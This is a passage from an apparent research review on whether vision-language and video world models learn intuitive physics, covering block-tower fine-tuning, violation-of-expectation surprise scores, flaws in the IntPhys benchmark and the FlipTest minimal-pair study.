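| Short towers, people's answers | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Small pyramids, correct answers | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.42 |

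Training on people's answers instead of the true outcomes doubled the model's agreement with people (κ) on the simulated towers. The higher accuracy of the model trained on the true outcomes can't explain much of the difference, because κ can still reach about 0.78 when a model is right on 76% of towers and a person on 67%.

On the photographs of real towers, the model trained on people's answers kept most of its fit to human judgments. It also judged the towers more accurately than the model trained on the correct answers. People may rely on cues that look much the same in a simulation and a photograph, such as a large overhang, whereas training on the correct answers also rewards the use of fine details peculiar to the simulation. The study did not test this explanation. Neither kind of training improved the match with people's answers on the pyramids.

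### Learning by trial and error

Children handle blocks as well as looking at them. In a follow-up, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, tested whether models would learn more general rules by trying things out. They used a newer model, Qwen3-VL, with eight billion parameters, and compared two kinds of training. In supervised training, the model saw the best answer to each problem. In reinforcement learning, it proposed 16 answers and received a reward for each. Training then made an answer more or less likely according to its advantage, which compares its reward rᵢ with the rewards for the whole group:

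Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

The model either judged whether a tower was stable or moved a misplaced block by giving distances as whole numbers. For a move, the reward depended on the distance d between the block's final position and the best one:

- 20 × exp(−d²) if the result was a stable tower
- 2 × exp(−d²) − 2 if it was not, with lower scores for moves that put the block inside the tower or below the floor
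- −5 if the program could not read the answer

The table gives some of the results after 10,000 training steps. Stability scores are percentages, and move scores are average rewards out of a maximum of 20.

| Trained to | Tested on | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge stability | The same task | 94% | 97% |
| Judge stability | Photographs of real towers | 60% | 59% |
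| Move the top block sideways | Judging stability | 79% | 62% |
| Judge stability | Moving the top block sideways | 10.6 | 12.2 |
| Move the top block sideways | The same task | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Move the top block sideways | Moving a block from beside the tower | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Move a block sideways and up | Moving the same block sideways only | 5.4 | 19.3 |

Models trained with either method learned the practised task almost perfectly, and neither method reliably produced better transfer. Some learning carried over between judging a tower's stability and moving its top block, which both depend on how far that block sticks out. Transfer doesn't account for all of the 79%, because the model was already above chance at judging stability before training.

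Models most clearly failed to transfer what they had learned between the two tasks with sideways moves. In both tasks, the solution is to move the block by its distance from the centre of the tower. The only difference is that in one task the block starts on the floor beside the tower, so it has further to go. Models trained on one task almost never built a stable tower in the other, so they had learned which numbers to give within the range of distances seen in training, but not the general rule.

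Some of the other failures came from the answer format. The model trained by reinforcement learning to move a block sideways and up often gave two numbers when the new task asked for one. Counting only its readable answers raises its reward from 5.4 to 12.8. When the same model had to judge stability, it gave unreadable replies for 5,770 of 10,000 towers but judged 74% of the rest correctly.

Because there are only 100 photographs, a score of 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing and indistinguishable from the human average of 65.6%.

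To find out whether the models had relevant knowledge that they failed to use, the team trained simple statistical models, called linear probes, to predict stability from the network's internal activations. The probes did very well, even when the network had not yet been trained on blocks. The team took this as a sign that the models had competence they did not turn into performance. But they point out that a few pixels along the middle of the picture are enough to determine whether one of these towers is stable. The probes may have relied on those pixels, in which case their success is weak evidence that the models know any physics.

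The older Qwen2.5-VL, with seven billion parameters, provides better evidence of hidden learning. After practice at moving the top block, it did no better at judging stability. But when it then received a little supervised training on stability, it learned faster than a copy without the earlier practice. The practice had therefore changed the model in a useful way that the direct test did not detect.

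This interaction is much more limited than a child's, because the model made a single move, received a number, and never saw the resulting tower. In another version, the model saw three pictures in a row showing the effects of two earlier moves before it chose its own. It learned this task well, but neither this model nor the one trained on single pictures could do the other's task.

### From physics puzzles to unfamiliar games

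Interaction is richer when a model can try again after it fails. In *ICPRL*, Xu, Bu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL on two physics puzzles. One involves placing a ball to set off a chain of collisions, and the other involves choosing a sequence of timed actions to make red balls drop off the screen. The model saw a record of its failed attempts at a puzzle before it tried again. A second copy of Qwen2.5-VL learned to predict whether an action would succeed, and a search program used these predictions to choose among the first model's suggested actions.

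The team then tested the system on four other games without further training. The table compares the seven-billion-parameter version with a program that acts at random.

| Game | Random actions | Model before training | Trained system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 18% | 21% | 47% |
| Cut the Rope | 11% | 9% | 21% |
| Pooltool, within 15 attempts | 48% | 27% | 71% |
| Pooltool, first attempt | 2% | 24% | 0% |
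| Kinetix | 21% | 14% | 19% |

On Pooltool, a billiards game, the trained system scored 71%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 26%, well below random play. Xu and colleagues emphasise that their system more than doubled o3's score, and describe the results as a genuine acquisition of physical dynamics. But the system never succeeded on its first attempt. The game offers only a few settings for speed and spin, so the system may have learned to vary its attempts after a failure instead of learning to predict a shot.

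Angry Birds, in which the player launches birds at pigs, provides the best evidence of transfer. The percentages fit a set of 34 levels, so the trained system solved 16 and random play solved six. Most of this gain came from the puzzle with the placed ball. The system solved 44% of levels after training on that puzzle alone and 26% after training only on the other. The transfer may depend on the similarity between the placed-ball puzzle and Angry Birds, since both involve setting one object in motion so that it hits others.

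### Why so little carries over

The models may have failed in Cubeworld because they were too small. The 2026 follow-up makes this less likely. A version of Qwen3-VL with 32 billion parameters did not transfer what it learned to any other task after reinforcement learning, and transferred only a little after supervised training. Two other models, with 11 and 12 billion parameters, did not transfer what they learned either. All these models are much weaker than the leading commercial models of late 2026, so the results do not rule out better transfer in those.

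The idea that the training material was too narrow has more support. Training on towers and pyramids together helped with the photographs. The conference version of the Cubeworld study, *Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition* (2025), also limits its conclusion to "task-specific fine-tuning", where the preprint used "fine-tuning". But training on two tasks is not always enough. In the follow-up, the team trained Qwen2.5-VL to move a block from beside a tower and then to judge towers with a misplaced top block. The model learned both tasks but could not combine them to move a misplaced top block.

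Training on varied synthetic problems has had broader but still uneven effects. In *SpatialBlock*, Ryu, Kim and Yang (2026) generated 15,000 problems about what a block structure looks like from another side or after a rotation, and what two structures form together. These problems test spatial reasoning, not stability. After training to answer directly, Qwen2.5-VL with seven billion parameters improved from 21% to 95% on new problems of the same kind. It also improved from 31% to 49% on MindCube, which tests imagining a whole scene from partial views and was the outside test most like the training problems. Its scores rose by only one or two points on two other spatial tests and fell by about one point on a general test of university-level questions.

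Training on simulated pictures can improve a model's performance on real photographs. Rizzoli (2025), in *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains*, reports that training on carefully controlled synthetic images improved performance on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, by 13%, and worked better than training on COCO's own full training set. However, Sachdeva (2026), in *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision Language Models*, found that training on one visual task can interfere with another, so adding tasks does not guarantee wider transfer.

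The adapters are a third possible cause. They had enough capacity for both Cubeworld tasks, since joint training worked. But training a small addition to a fixed network may more easily produce a shortcut than change how the network represents objects. Neither Cubeworld nor the follow-up compared adapters with training the whole network, so this explanation is untested.

The tasks combine perception with reasoning, and training may improve one without the other. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) used two synthetic tasks to separate perception from reasoning, and found that further training consistently improved reasoning more.

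*CausalPool* (Cui, 2025) reports a similar split in training on causal questions. Cui generated 16,384 simulated clips of a moving billiard ball and trained copies of the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on different questions about the clips. Guessing would score 25%.

| Training | What would have happened if…? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 38% |
| Counterfactual questions only | 70% | 45% |
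| Descriptive questions only | 38% | 84% |

A person would need to know how the ball moved before working out how a faster ball would have moved. The model trained on counterfactual questions did well on them, but its score for describing the clips rose by only seven points. Cui concludes that it learned to predict outcomes from the wording of the questions while largely ignoring the video. Asking the same questions without the video would test this directly.

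Some researchers therefore train perception separately. In *Physics Context Builders*, Balazadeh, Ataei and colleagues (2025) trained small models to describe physical scenes in words, then passed the descriptions to larger models that did the reasoning. Their data included 4,864 simulated scenes of stacked objects, with questions about the objects and their stability. They report that the approach carried over from simulations to real scenes. *Caption This, Reason That* found that models that struggle to reason about a picture often do much better when they reason from their own caption of it. In those cases, the model had already extracted the information it needed from the picture but failed to use it until it was in words.

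## Impossible events and surprise in video models

Researchers test what video world models have learned about physics using violation of expectation, a method from infant research. In 1985 the psychologists Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until the infants lost interest. They then put a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the hidden box. In the impossible event, it swung on through the space where the box stood. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, which suggested they expected the hidden box to still be there and block the screen.

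### The surprise score

For a video model, prediction error takes the place of looking time. In V-JEPA's case, it is the distance between the code that the model predicts from a few context frames and the code of the frames that actually follow:

E(t) = ‖predicted code − actual code‖₁

Here t is the frame where the context begins, and the bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. Garrido and colleagues started a new prediction at every second frame and averaged the errors over the whole video. The surprise score for a matched pair is

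S = E(impossible video) − E(possible video)

and a positive score counts as a correct answer. "Surprise" is only a name for this number.

V-JEPA's average error differs only slightly between possible and impossible events. For videos about object permanence, it was about 0.57 when the event was impossible and 0.56 when it was possible. The errors of individual videos had a standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.016, which is larger than that gap. Most of the error therefore reflects how hard a video is to predict, regardless of whether its events are possible, and researchers need matched pairs of videos to detect the effect of an impossible event. To judge videos one at a time, Garrido and colleagues got better results from each video's highest error than from its average, because an impossible event lasts only a moment.

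### Why the videos come in sets of four

Even in a matched pair, the impossible video may be harder to predict for a reason unrelated to physics. IntPhys, a benchmark of simulated videos, therefore uses sets of four videos, and its successor, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), keeps this design. In one *IntPhys 2* scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that may have a brick obstacle.

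| | The ball changes course | The ball rolls straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the path | possible | impossible |
| Clear path | impossible | possible |

Suppose the obstacle adds an amount b to the prediction error, a change of course adds c, and a violation of physics adds v. The errors on the two impossible videos then add up to b + c + 2v, and the errors on the two possible videos add up to b + c. Subtracting the second total from the first cancels the effects of the obstacle and the change of course, leaving 2v.

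The design also gives only 50% to a model that merely predicts changes of course poorly. The surprise score is v − c for the pair with the obstacle and v + c for the pair without it, where v is the surprise caused by the violation and c is the surprise caused by the change of course. If v is zero, the model gets one pair right and the other wrong. However, c cancels across the pairs only if the two effects are additive, and the design cannot remove a cue that occurs in both impossible videos and in neither possible one.

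### Physical expectations from natural video

Lake and colleagues had left open whether networks could learn intuitive physics, and in 2025 Garrido and colleagues argued that networks can. They trained V-JEPA on natural videos, such as cooking tutorials and people playing sport, by hiding parts of each video and having the network predict its own internal representation of the hidden parts. They did not train it to judge which events were possible.

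V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98% of the IntPhys pairs. It scored 66% on GRASP, a set of simulated videos covering ten physical properties, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses filmed scenes. A model that predicts pixels and two VLMs of the time, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than untrained networks. Even a version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video, repeated many times, scored above 70% on each of the three properties in IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a system can acquire intuitive physics without the innate "core knowledge" of objects that some psychologists attribute to infants.

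The results varied greatly between properties. On GRASP, a smaller V-JEPA scored 98% on support (whether an object stays up on a platform) and 75% on gravity. It did no better than untrained networks on solidity, collisions or constancy of colour. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions between objects may be too rare in the training videos, or may need a frame rate that the model cannot handle.

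GRASP is also an imperfect test of this kind, because its designers meant researchers to judge each video separately and the paired videos differ in accidental ways. Untrained networks scored 58% on support, so their score is a better baseline than 50%.

For each property, Garrido and colleagues also reported the result from the context length that worked best. These results show the best the model could achieve, not what a tester would find with settings chosen in advance, although using one fixed length for all properties lowered V-JEPA's scores only slightly.

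### The fall on IntPhys 2

IntPhys 2 has 1,416 videos with realistic lighting and textures, many with a moving camera. It tests whether models recognize that objects persist, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and don't pass through one another. Every violation involves something hidden for a while, often for longer than in earlier benchmarks. The table shows percent accuracy on the main set and on a held-out set whose answers are not public.

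| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main | IntPhys 2, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.75 | 54.65 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos (4 billion parameters) | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | not given | 53.75 | 53.2 |
| People | not given | 96.4 | 92.4 |

People and models did different tasks. Each person first watched ten videos of possible events to get used to the simulation, then rated single videos from 1 (completely implausible) to 4 (very plausible). Three people rated each video, and the majority vote determined the result. The VLMs also judged single videos, but they received an explanation in the prompt instead of the ten examples, which did not fit into their input. For the video world models, Bordes and colleagues compared the models' errors on the two videos in each pair, which is easier than judging one video.

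The scoring method raised both the human and the model scores. The human score of 96.4% is based on the majority answer of three raters, which is more reliable than one person's answer. If the raters' mistakes were independent, it would correspond to about 89% for an individual. For the models, Bordes and colleagues tried different combinations of prompts, frame counts and other settings, often about a dozen, and reported the best result on the main set. These choices fall far short of explaining the gap of almost 40 points between humans and models.

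How the settings are chosen affects whether the best models beat chance. On the main set of 506 pairs, random guessing would score between 45.7% and 54.3% about 95% of the time. V-JEPA's score is within that range, and although V-JEPA 2 scored above it, the best of several rounds of random guessing often would too. When another team later chose the settings on separate videos, V-JEPA 2 scored 53.8%, which is within the range.

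Bordes and colleagues attribute the drop in performance mainly to limited memory, since V-JEPA processes only a few seconds of video at a time and can lose track of an object that stays hidden. Camera movement alone cannot explain the drop, because the models also did poorly when the camera was still.

### A flaw in the original benchmark

Part of the fall may have another cause. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original IntPhys contains a shortcut. Each impossible video joins the beginning of one rendered video to the end of another, often while a screen hides the object. Every rendering has its own faint noise, one or two steps on a 0-to-255 brightness scale. People cannot see this noise, but it changes abruptly at the join.

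The team wrote a simple detector that finds the first frame where two paired videos differ and picks the video whose background changes more at that frame as the impossible one. The detector has no information about objects or motion, yet it identified the impossible video in 99.8% of 6,480 pairs. Grouping the videos in sets of four does not prevent this shortcut, because both impossible videos in a set contain a join and neither possible video does.

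The team then made a corrected version in which the noise continues smoothly across the join, and retested several models. AVJ-WM is the team's own world model.

| | Original IntPhys | Corrected IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, version H | 87.3% | 69.4% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2.1, version G | 92.4% | 64.6% | 47.2% |
| AVJ-WM | 99.4% | 70.8% | 49.0% |

Scores of 65% to 71% on thousands of pairs are far above chance, so these models respond to something besides the join, though unevenly. V-JEPA 2 scored 83% on continuous motion but only 53% on whether an object keeps its shape. Villar-Corrales and colleagues did not retest the V-JEPA model that had scored 98%, so nobody knows how much of its score came from the join. Garrido and colleagues also reported that V-JEPA matched or beat people on the private IntPhys test videos, but that comparison is now doubtful for the same reason.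 The drop from 98% to 54% probably reflects both harder scenes and the loss of a shortcut.

### Scores in 2026

By late 2026 the best VLMs scored well above the video world models on IntPhys 2. Villar-Corrales and colleagues quote scores of 77.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 74.6% for Gemini-4 Argon from a public dashboard run by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS). CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* says that it tests the models itself rather than using developers' scores. GPT-6 Astra still scores 15 to 19 points below people, depending on which human figure is the right comparison. All the video world models that Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested scored within the range expected from guessing, even though they judged matched pairs of videos, which is easier than judging each video on its own as the VLMs did.

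This reverses the results of early 2025, when V-JEPA did well on IntPhys and the VLMs were near chance. Garrido and colleagues cautioned at the time that their results did not rule out such progress. The scores do not show how the newer VLMs reach their answers, and the labels of the main set have been public since 2025, so the models could have been trained on them. This is less of a risk with the held-out set, because Meta FAIR keeps the correct answers for its 344 videos private and scores submissions only through its *Leaderboard*.

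The VLMs do not lead on every test of physics. Villar-Corrales and colleagues also built IntPhys-X, in which a model has to match a sound to the right silent video, or a silent video to the right sound, for instance by comparing the number of drum strikes it hears with the number it sees. On the scenarios without an earlier context clip, Gemini-4 Argon averaged 65.3% and JEP-AV, the team's much more specialised audio-visual model, averaged 65.5%. Chance is 50%, and people score between 84% and 99%.

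### Surprise in the right place

An average over a whole video doesn't show where the error occurred. A model might make a large error where a ball has vanished, or a slightly larger error on an unrelated patch of background. To separate these cases, Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked the first frame at which the object differs between the possible and impossible videos, and the patches where the difference appears. They then computed the surprise score from those patches alone.

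One V-JEPA model was trained on BabyView, a collection of about 868 hours of video from head cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months. A copy saved early in training was tested on 150 pairs from Physical Concepts, a set of short simulated videos.

| | Correct on the whole video | Wrong on the whole video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the marked patches | 47 | 24 |
| Wrong on the marked patches | 19 | 60 |

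The two scores disagreed on 43 pairs, or 28.7%. In one pair, the score at the violation was clearly positive (0.069), but errors elsewhere brought the average below zero. In another, the score at the violation was negative (−0.032), but background differences made the average slightly positive, so it counted as correct.

This copy of the model was right on only 44% of pairs by the whole-video score and 47% by the local one, so the two scores disagree but neither detects violations. Their rate of agreement also depends on when the copy was saved. It was about 89% before training, dropped to about 59%, and returned to about 89% by the end of training.

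Results from other models give better evidence that the location of the error matters. Xu and Cai tested a model trained on SAYCam, another collection of infants' head-camera video. Its score on continuous motion fell from about 80% to 54% when they counted only the marked patches, so most of its apparent success came from elsewhere in the picture. Under the same restriction, the score of a much larger V-JEPA model trained on internet video rose from about 68% to 73%.

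The local score can also be misleading. In one IntPhys pair, three of the four models made a larger error on the possible video than on the impossible one at the location of the violation. Xu and Cai suggest that this may be because an object moves there only in the possible video. Empty background is easy to predict, even when an object should be there.

### Training on what infants see

Infants learn about objects from far less visual experience than internet video provides, so the kind of experience may matter more than the amount. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* by training a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of recordings from three children aged 6 to 32 months. The model scored 50% on IntPhys 2. In their test, V-JEPA 2, which was trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%, and a V-JEPA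 model trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%.

Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough. They suggest adding data about the child's own movements, since children learn partly by acting and seeing what happens. The suggestion is reasonable, but the experiment gives it little support, because a test on which every model scores at chance cannot show whether models learn more from one kind of video than another.

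The models also differ in how much video they processed during training, counting repeats. Xu and Cai estimate from the saved files that the SAYCam model processed the equivalent of only about 260 hours. The model trained on 128 hours of tutorials processed its videos repeatedly, for the equivalent of about 30 years.

Xu and Cai's own BabyView model was trained for longer than the SAYCam model but still scored near 50% on Physical Concepts and reached the mid-50s on the original IntPhys. It had processed about a hundredth as many clips as the large V-JEPA model. A fair comparison would require training two identical networks for equally long, one on infants' video and the other on internet video, and testing them on material where at least one succeeds.

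### Mirrored, upside-down and reversed videos

Many impossible events also involve unusual motion. An object that teleports breaks a law of physics, but it also produces a jump between frames that almost never occurs in natural video. A model that has learned only which motions are common would therefore also make a large prediction error. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, a conference poster from MIT, tried to distinguish sensitivity to physics from sensitivity to unusual motion by transforming whole videos.

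Swapping left and right in a video leaves its events as physically possible as before. Turning the video upside down makes objects fall upwards, and playing it backwards reverses effects of gravity and momentum. Hu and colleagues reason that all three changes preserve the low-level statistics of motion, so a model that has learned physics should respond to the upside-down and backwards videos but not to the mirrored one.

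On GRASP, V-JEPA's error rose for the upside-down and reversed videos but not for the mirrored ones. On IntPhys, it rose only for the mirrored videos. The IntPhys result is odd because mirroring a video doesn't make its physics any less plausible, and V-JEPA's usual training includes mirrored videos. The GRASP result is not conclusive either, because an upside-down room looks unfamiliar even when nothing in it moves. The poster's summary gives no effect sizes, but the conflict between the two benchmarks is still a good reason not to generalise from either one.

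### What prediction error measures

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested directly whether prediction error follows physics or motion. They simulated a ball dropping towards either a solid platform or an opening. In half of the videos the ball stopped at the height of the platform, and in the other half it kept falling. The ball can stop only if the platform is there and keep falling only if the opening is, so the design is crossed in the same way as the one with the ball and the brick.

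In both settings, V-JEPA 2 made a larger error on average when the ball stopped. If only the opening had been tested, where stopping is impossible, the model would have seemed to detect the violation. But on the platform, where the ball should stop, the larger error was for the expected outcome. In the earlier sum, the effect of the motion, c, outweighed any effect of the violation, v.

The team also tried to flag impossible events as a robot's safety monitor might, using a fixed error threshold chosen on separate videos. The threshold falsely flagged about 69% of the possible events, including every one in which a ball came to rest on the platform.

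Other changes affected the error in ways unrelated to physical law. Although a still image is easy to predict, freezing a video on one frame usually raised the error, probably because the model had learned from moving video. Shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered the error.

A positive surprise score is useful evidence only when the design balances motion and appearance and the files contain no hidden cue. Even then, it shows only that the model's predictions depend on something correlated with the violation, which may not be a general rule about objects. A score near zero does not show that the network lacks relevant information, because that information may have little influence on the total error.

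Researchers can look for such information with linear probes, the simple statistical models also used in the block-tower study. Hristov and colleagues trained probes on V-JEPA 2's internal activations for some IntPhys 2 scenes and tested them on others. The probes separated possible from impossible events 57.9% of the time, compared with 50.0% for probes that used only simple colour and motion statistics. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports 55% to 68% for a range of networks on the same benchmark. Models that generate video did about as well on this benchmark as models like V-JEPA, although they often fail to track the point at which an outcome changes.

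Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*. Their probes' accuracy jumped from near chance to about 85–95% roughly a third of the way through V-JEPA 2's layers. The direction of objects' motion became readable at the same depth, but in an almost entirely separate part of the model's internal code. Joseph and colleagues take this as evidence against an internal physics engine, which would reuse one description of the motion for every question. However, they trained the probes on the original IntPhys videos, months before Villar-Corrales and colleagues reported the flaw. The probes may have learned to detect the join, so the experiment needs to be repeated on the corrected videos.

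### The same dispute about infants

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether infants who look longer at an impossible event are responding to its impossibility or to something simpler. The drawbridge study partly guarded against the simpler explanation, because the infants had already grown bored with the full swing of the screen, which made the impossible event the more familiar one. Baillargeon and colleagues also ran a control with the box beside the screen, out of its path, and the results supported the view that infants were responding to the impossibility.

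In 1999, Susan Rivera and colleagues ran the experiment without first getting infants used to the full swing. Infants looked longer at the full swing by about the same amount whether or not the box was in the way. Rivera and colleagues concluded that infants simply prefer to watch more movement. Hristov and colleagues' falling-ball test supports a similar explanation for V-JEPA 2, although a stop raised the model's error, not a longer movement. The case for early knowledge of objects in infants rests on many designs with different controls, so one disputed experiment does not settle it.

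Xu and Cai point out that psychologists have also found that a total or average can hide the response of interest. In 2016, Yeung and colleagues tracked where infants looked and found a sensitivity to unexpected events that total looking time had missed. In 2012, Sirois and Jackson measured infants' pupil size from moment to moment during an object-permanence task and found changes that an average over the whole event would have hidden.

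## Near-identical scenes with opposite outcomes

Infants learn in stages what holds a box up. Baillargeon (2001), in *Language, Brain, and Cognitive Development*, describes experiments in which infants saw a box in various positions relative to a platform. At three months, they expect the box to stay up if it touches the platform at all, but at about six and a half months, they expect it to stay up only if more than half of its base rests on the platform.

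In *The Flip Test*, Luo and colleagues applied this logic to 11 video world models. They gave each model a picture and a prompt that named the possible outcomes, then recorded which outcome the generated video showed rather than computing a surprise score.

In each task, one quantity decides what happens. The team calls it the margin, m(s), where s is the physical state of the scene:

y(s) = 1 if m(s) > 0, and y(s) = 0 otherwise

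Here y(s) = 1 means that a particular event, such as a fall, happens. For a box at the edge of a desk, the margin is how far the box's centre of mass lies past the edge. A 20 cm cube whose centre is 8 mm inside the edge has a margin of −8 mm and stays on the desk. Sliding it 16 mm outwards changes the margin to +8 mm, and the cube falls. For a ball on the mouth of a pipe, the margin is the pipe's inner radius minus the ball's radius.

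### Pairs on either side of the boundary

The first level of the benchmark, FlipTest, has 300 minimal pairs, half from 10 simulated tasks and half from 15 tasks with realistic scenes. In the simulated tasks, the two pictures in a pair lie equally far on either side of the boundary between the two outcomes and share the same camera position, materials and background. A model solves a pair only if it shows the right outcome for both pictures, so random guessing solves 25% of pairs on average and giving the same answer every time solves none.

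The best model, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 31.3% of the real pairs and 5.3% of the simulated ones, an average of 18.3%. No model did better in simulation, and none solved any pair with the box. Size and specialised training made little difference. Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super, built for robotics and other physical tasks, averaged 13.7%, and the general video generator Wan2.2 averaged 14.0% with or without extra training in reasoning.

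These scores are below chance because the models rarely changed their prediction, not because they got the physics backwards. The table adds up the results of all 11 models.

| Result for the pair | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Right outcome for both pictures | 60 | 307 |
| Same outcome for both pictures | 857 | 912 |
| Opposite outcomes, the wrong way round | 42 | 55 |
| At least one video unclear, or the judges disagreed | 691 | 376 |

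When the models showed opposite outcomes for two real pictures, they had them the right way round about 85% of the time. In simulation the figure was 59%, which is hard to distinguish from a coin toss. This difference is not visible when scores are only compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 got 47 of the 150 real pairs right and at most four the wrong way round, which guessing would almost never produce, even though its score of 31.3% is within the 18% to 32% range where a guesser would usually score.

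The real pairs are easier partly because some of them differ in more than a small distance. One task, for example, compares a brush loaded with paint to a clean one. In the easiest task, a hand holds either a smaller or a larger cup above another cup, and the models solved 52.7% of these pairs. They solved only 4.5% of the real pairs with an object at the edge of a table, which are the most similar to the infant experiments.

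### Control steps and sweeps

A model might pass a pair because it changes its prediction at any small change in the picture. The second level tests for this with groups of four simulated pictures, at margins of −3δ, −δ, +δ and +3δ. If δ is 10 mm, the centre of the box is 30 mm inside the edge, then 10 mm inside, 10 mm past and 30 mm past. Every step moves the box by 20 mm, but only the middle one changes what happens. The measure is

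selective sensitivity = share of middle steps where the prediction flips − share of outer steps where it flips

This score is zero for a model that never changes its prediction and averages zero for one that changes it at random. The video models scored between −0.07 and +0.07, and none differed reliably from zero. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a VLM that answered in text from the same pictures, changed its prediction on 61% of the middle steps and 15% of the outer ones, for a score of +0.46.

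The third level locates the point where the prediction changes. In four of the simulated tasks, the team varied the margin in 30 small steps per scene, most of them close to the boundary, for a total of 480 pictures. The true outcome switches abruptly at a margin of zero. The three video models predicted the event at most six percentage points more often past the boundary than before it. Gemini 4 Argon, a newer VLM, predicted it 62 points more often, although it began predicting the event slightly too early.

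### Judges, edited pictures and single videos

All the results for video models depend on the two VLMs that classified the videos, which agreed on 85.8% of them. Gemini 3.6 Flash matched the human label on 79% of the 600 videos that the team labelled by hand. If a judge misread 21% of all videos at random, even a perfect model would solve only about 62% of the pairs. Requiring both judges to be right lowers scores further. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but judging errors of this size cannot explain scores of 5%.

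Only 59 of the 300 "real" pictures come from footage the team filmed. The other 241 are edited photographs or staged synthetic pictures. The team assigned their outcomes by design, for instance by moving an object past the edge of a table, and nobody observed what happened next. Editing keeps the rest of the picture the same, but it may leave traces or produce a scene whose outcome is less certain than its label implies.

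Each model also generated only one video per picture, although video generators produce different results from run to run. Suppose a model makes the box fall in 30% of its videos for the stable picture and 70% for the unstable one. With one video each, it would get both pictures right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Averages over many pairs would still reveal that the model is sensitive to the difference, but a failure on one pair would be weak evidence that it can't tell those two pictures apart.

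### Reading, predicting and drawing

To find where the video models go wrong, Luo and colleagues divided the task into three stages: perception (reading the state of the scene), dynamics (working out what happens next) and rendering (drawing it). Video models do all three inside one network, so Luo and colleagues compared these models with systems that skip a stage or do it separately.

They built three such systems on Gemini 4 Argon. The first answered directly in text, so it didn't need to draw anything. The second wrote and ran Python code to measure the picture before answering. The third also rebuilt the scene in the physics simulator MuJoCo and took its answer from the simulation.

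| System | Real pairs solved | Sweep pictures correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |
| Best video model | 31.3% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon, direct answer | 87.3% | 74.2% |
| With measurement | 93.3% | over 99% |
| With measurement and simulation | over 91% | 98% |

The benefit of measurement is clearest near the boundary. At the closest steps, Gemini 4 Argon's direct answers were right only 38% of the time, because it consistently erred in one direction within each task. With measurement, it was right 94% of the time at those steps, and its only three mistakes on the 480 sweep pictures were on seesaws that were almost balanced.

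The system recorded an answer based on its measurements before running a simulation, and that answer was usually right. Simulation changed the answer in only 4 of 761 runs, three times for the better and once for the worse. The team concludes that physics is the easy part once a system has measured the scene. That is true here largely because the tasks were designed so that one quantity decides each outcome. A pile of irregular objects might require much more calculation after the measurements. When simulation failed, the cause was often a mistake in rebuilding the scene. For example, a stack of books that leaned on a prop in the picture stood on its own in the simulator.

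To test drawing separately from prediction, the team stated the correct outcome in the video models' prompts. Every model improved, and the best model's score rose from 18.3% to 73.7% (86.7% on real pairs and 60.7% on simulated ones). Using a single judge for these videos made the scoring slightly more lenient, but this explains little of the rise. The models can therefore often draw an outcome they fail to predict. Drawing is still a weakness, because even the best model failed on more than a quarter of the pairs.

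Luo and colleagues attribute the remaining failure mainly to perception, but the evidence is indirect. Gemini 4 Argon's success shows that the picture contains the necessary information, but Gemini is a different network from the video model, which might represent the box's position accurately and still not use it to determine the outcome. Stating the outcome removes the need for both perceiving the position and predicting the motion, so it can't show which one fails. A better test would give the video model the measurement without the outcome, for example by stating that the centre of the box is 10 mm past the edge. If the model then made the box fall, the problem would be perception. If it didn't, the model would also have trouble predicting what happens from the position.

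### Is measuring a scene human-like?

The measuring system clearly succeeds on accuracy. It is harder to say whether it resembles people, because Luo and colleagues did not test any people on FlipTest.

In *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability* (Liu, Ayzenberg and Lourenco, 2024), adults and children aged five and six saw a tilted object at the edge of a table and judged whether it would fall to the ground or back onto the table. Simple statistical models based on the object's geometry, especially the position of its centre of mass, fitted their answers well without simulating the fall. This suggests that people could judge simple cases from geometry alone, even if they use mental simulation for complicated ones such as towers of ten blocks.

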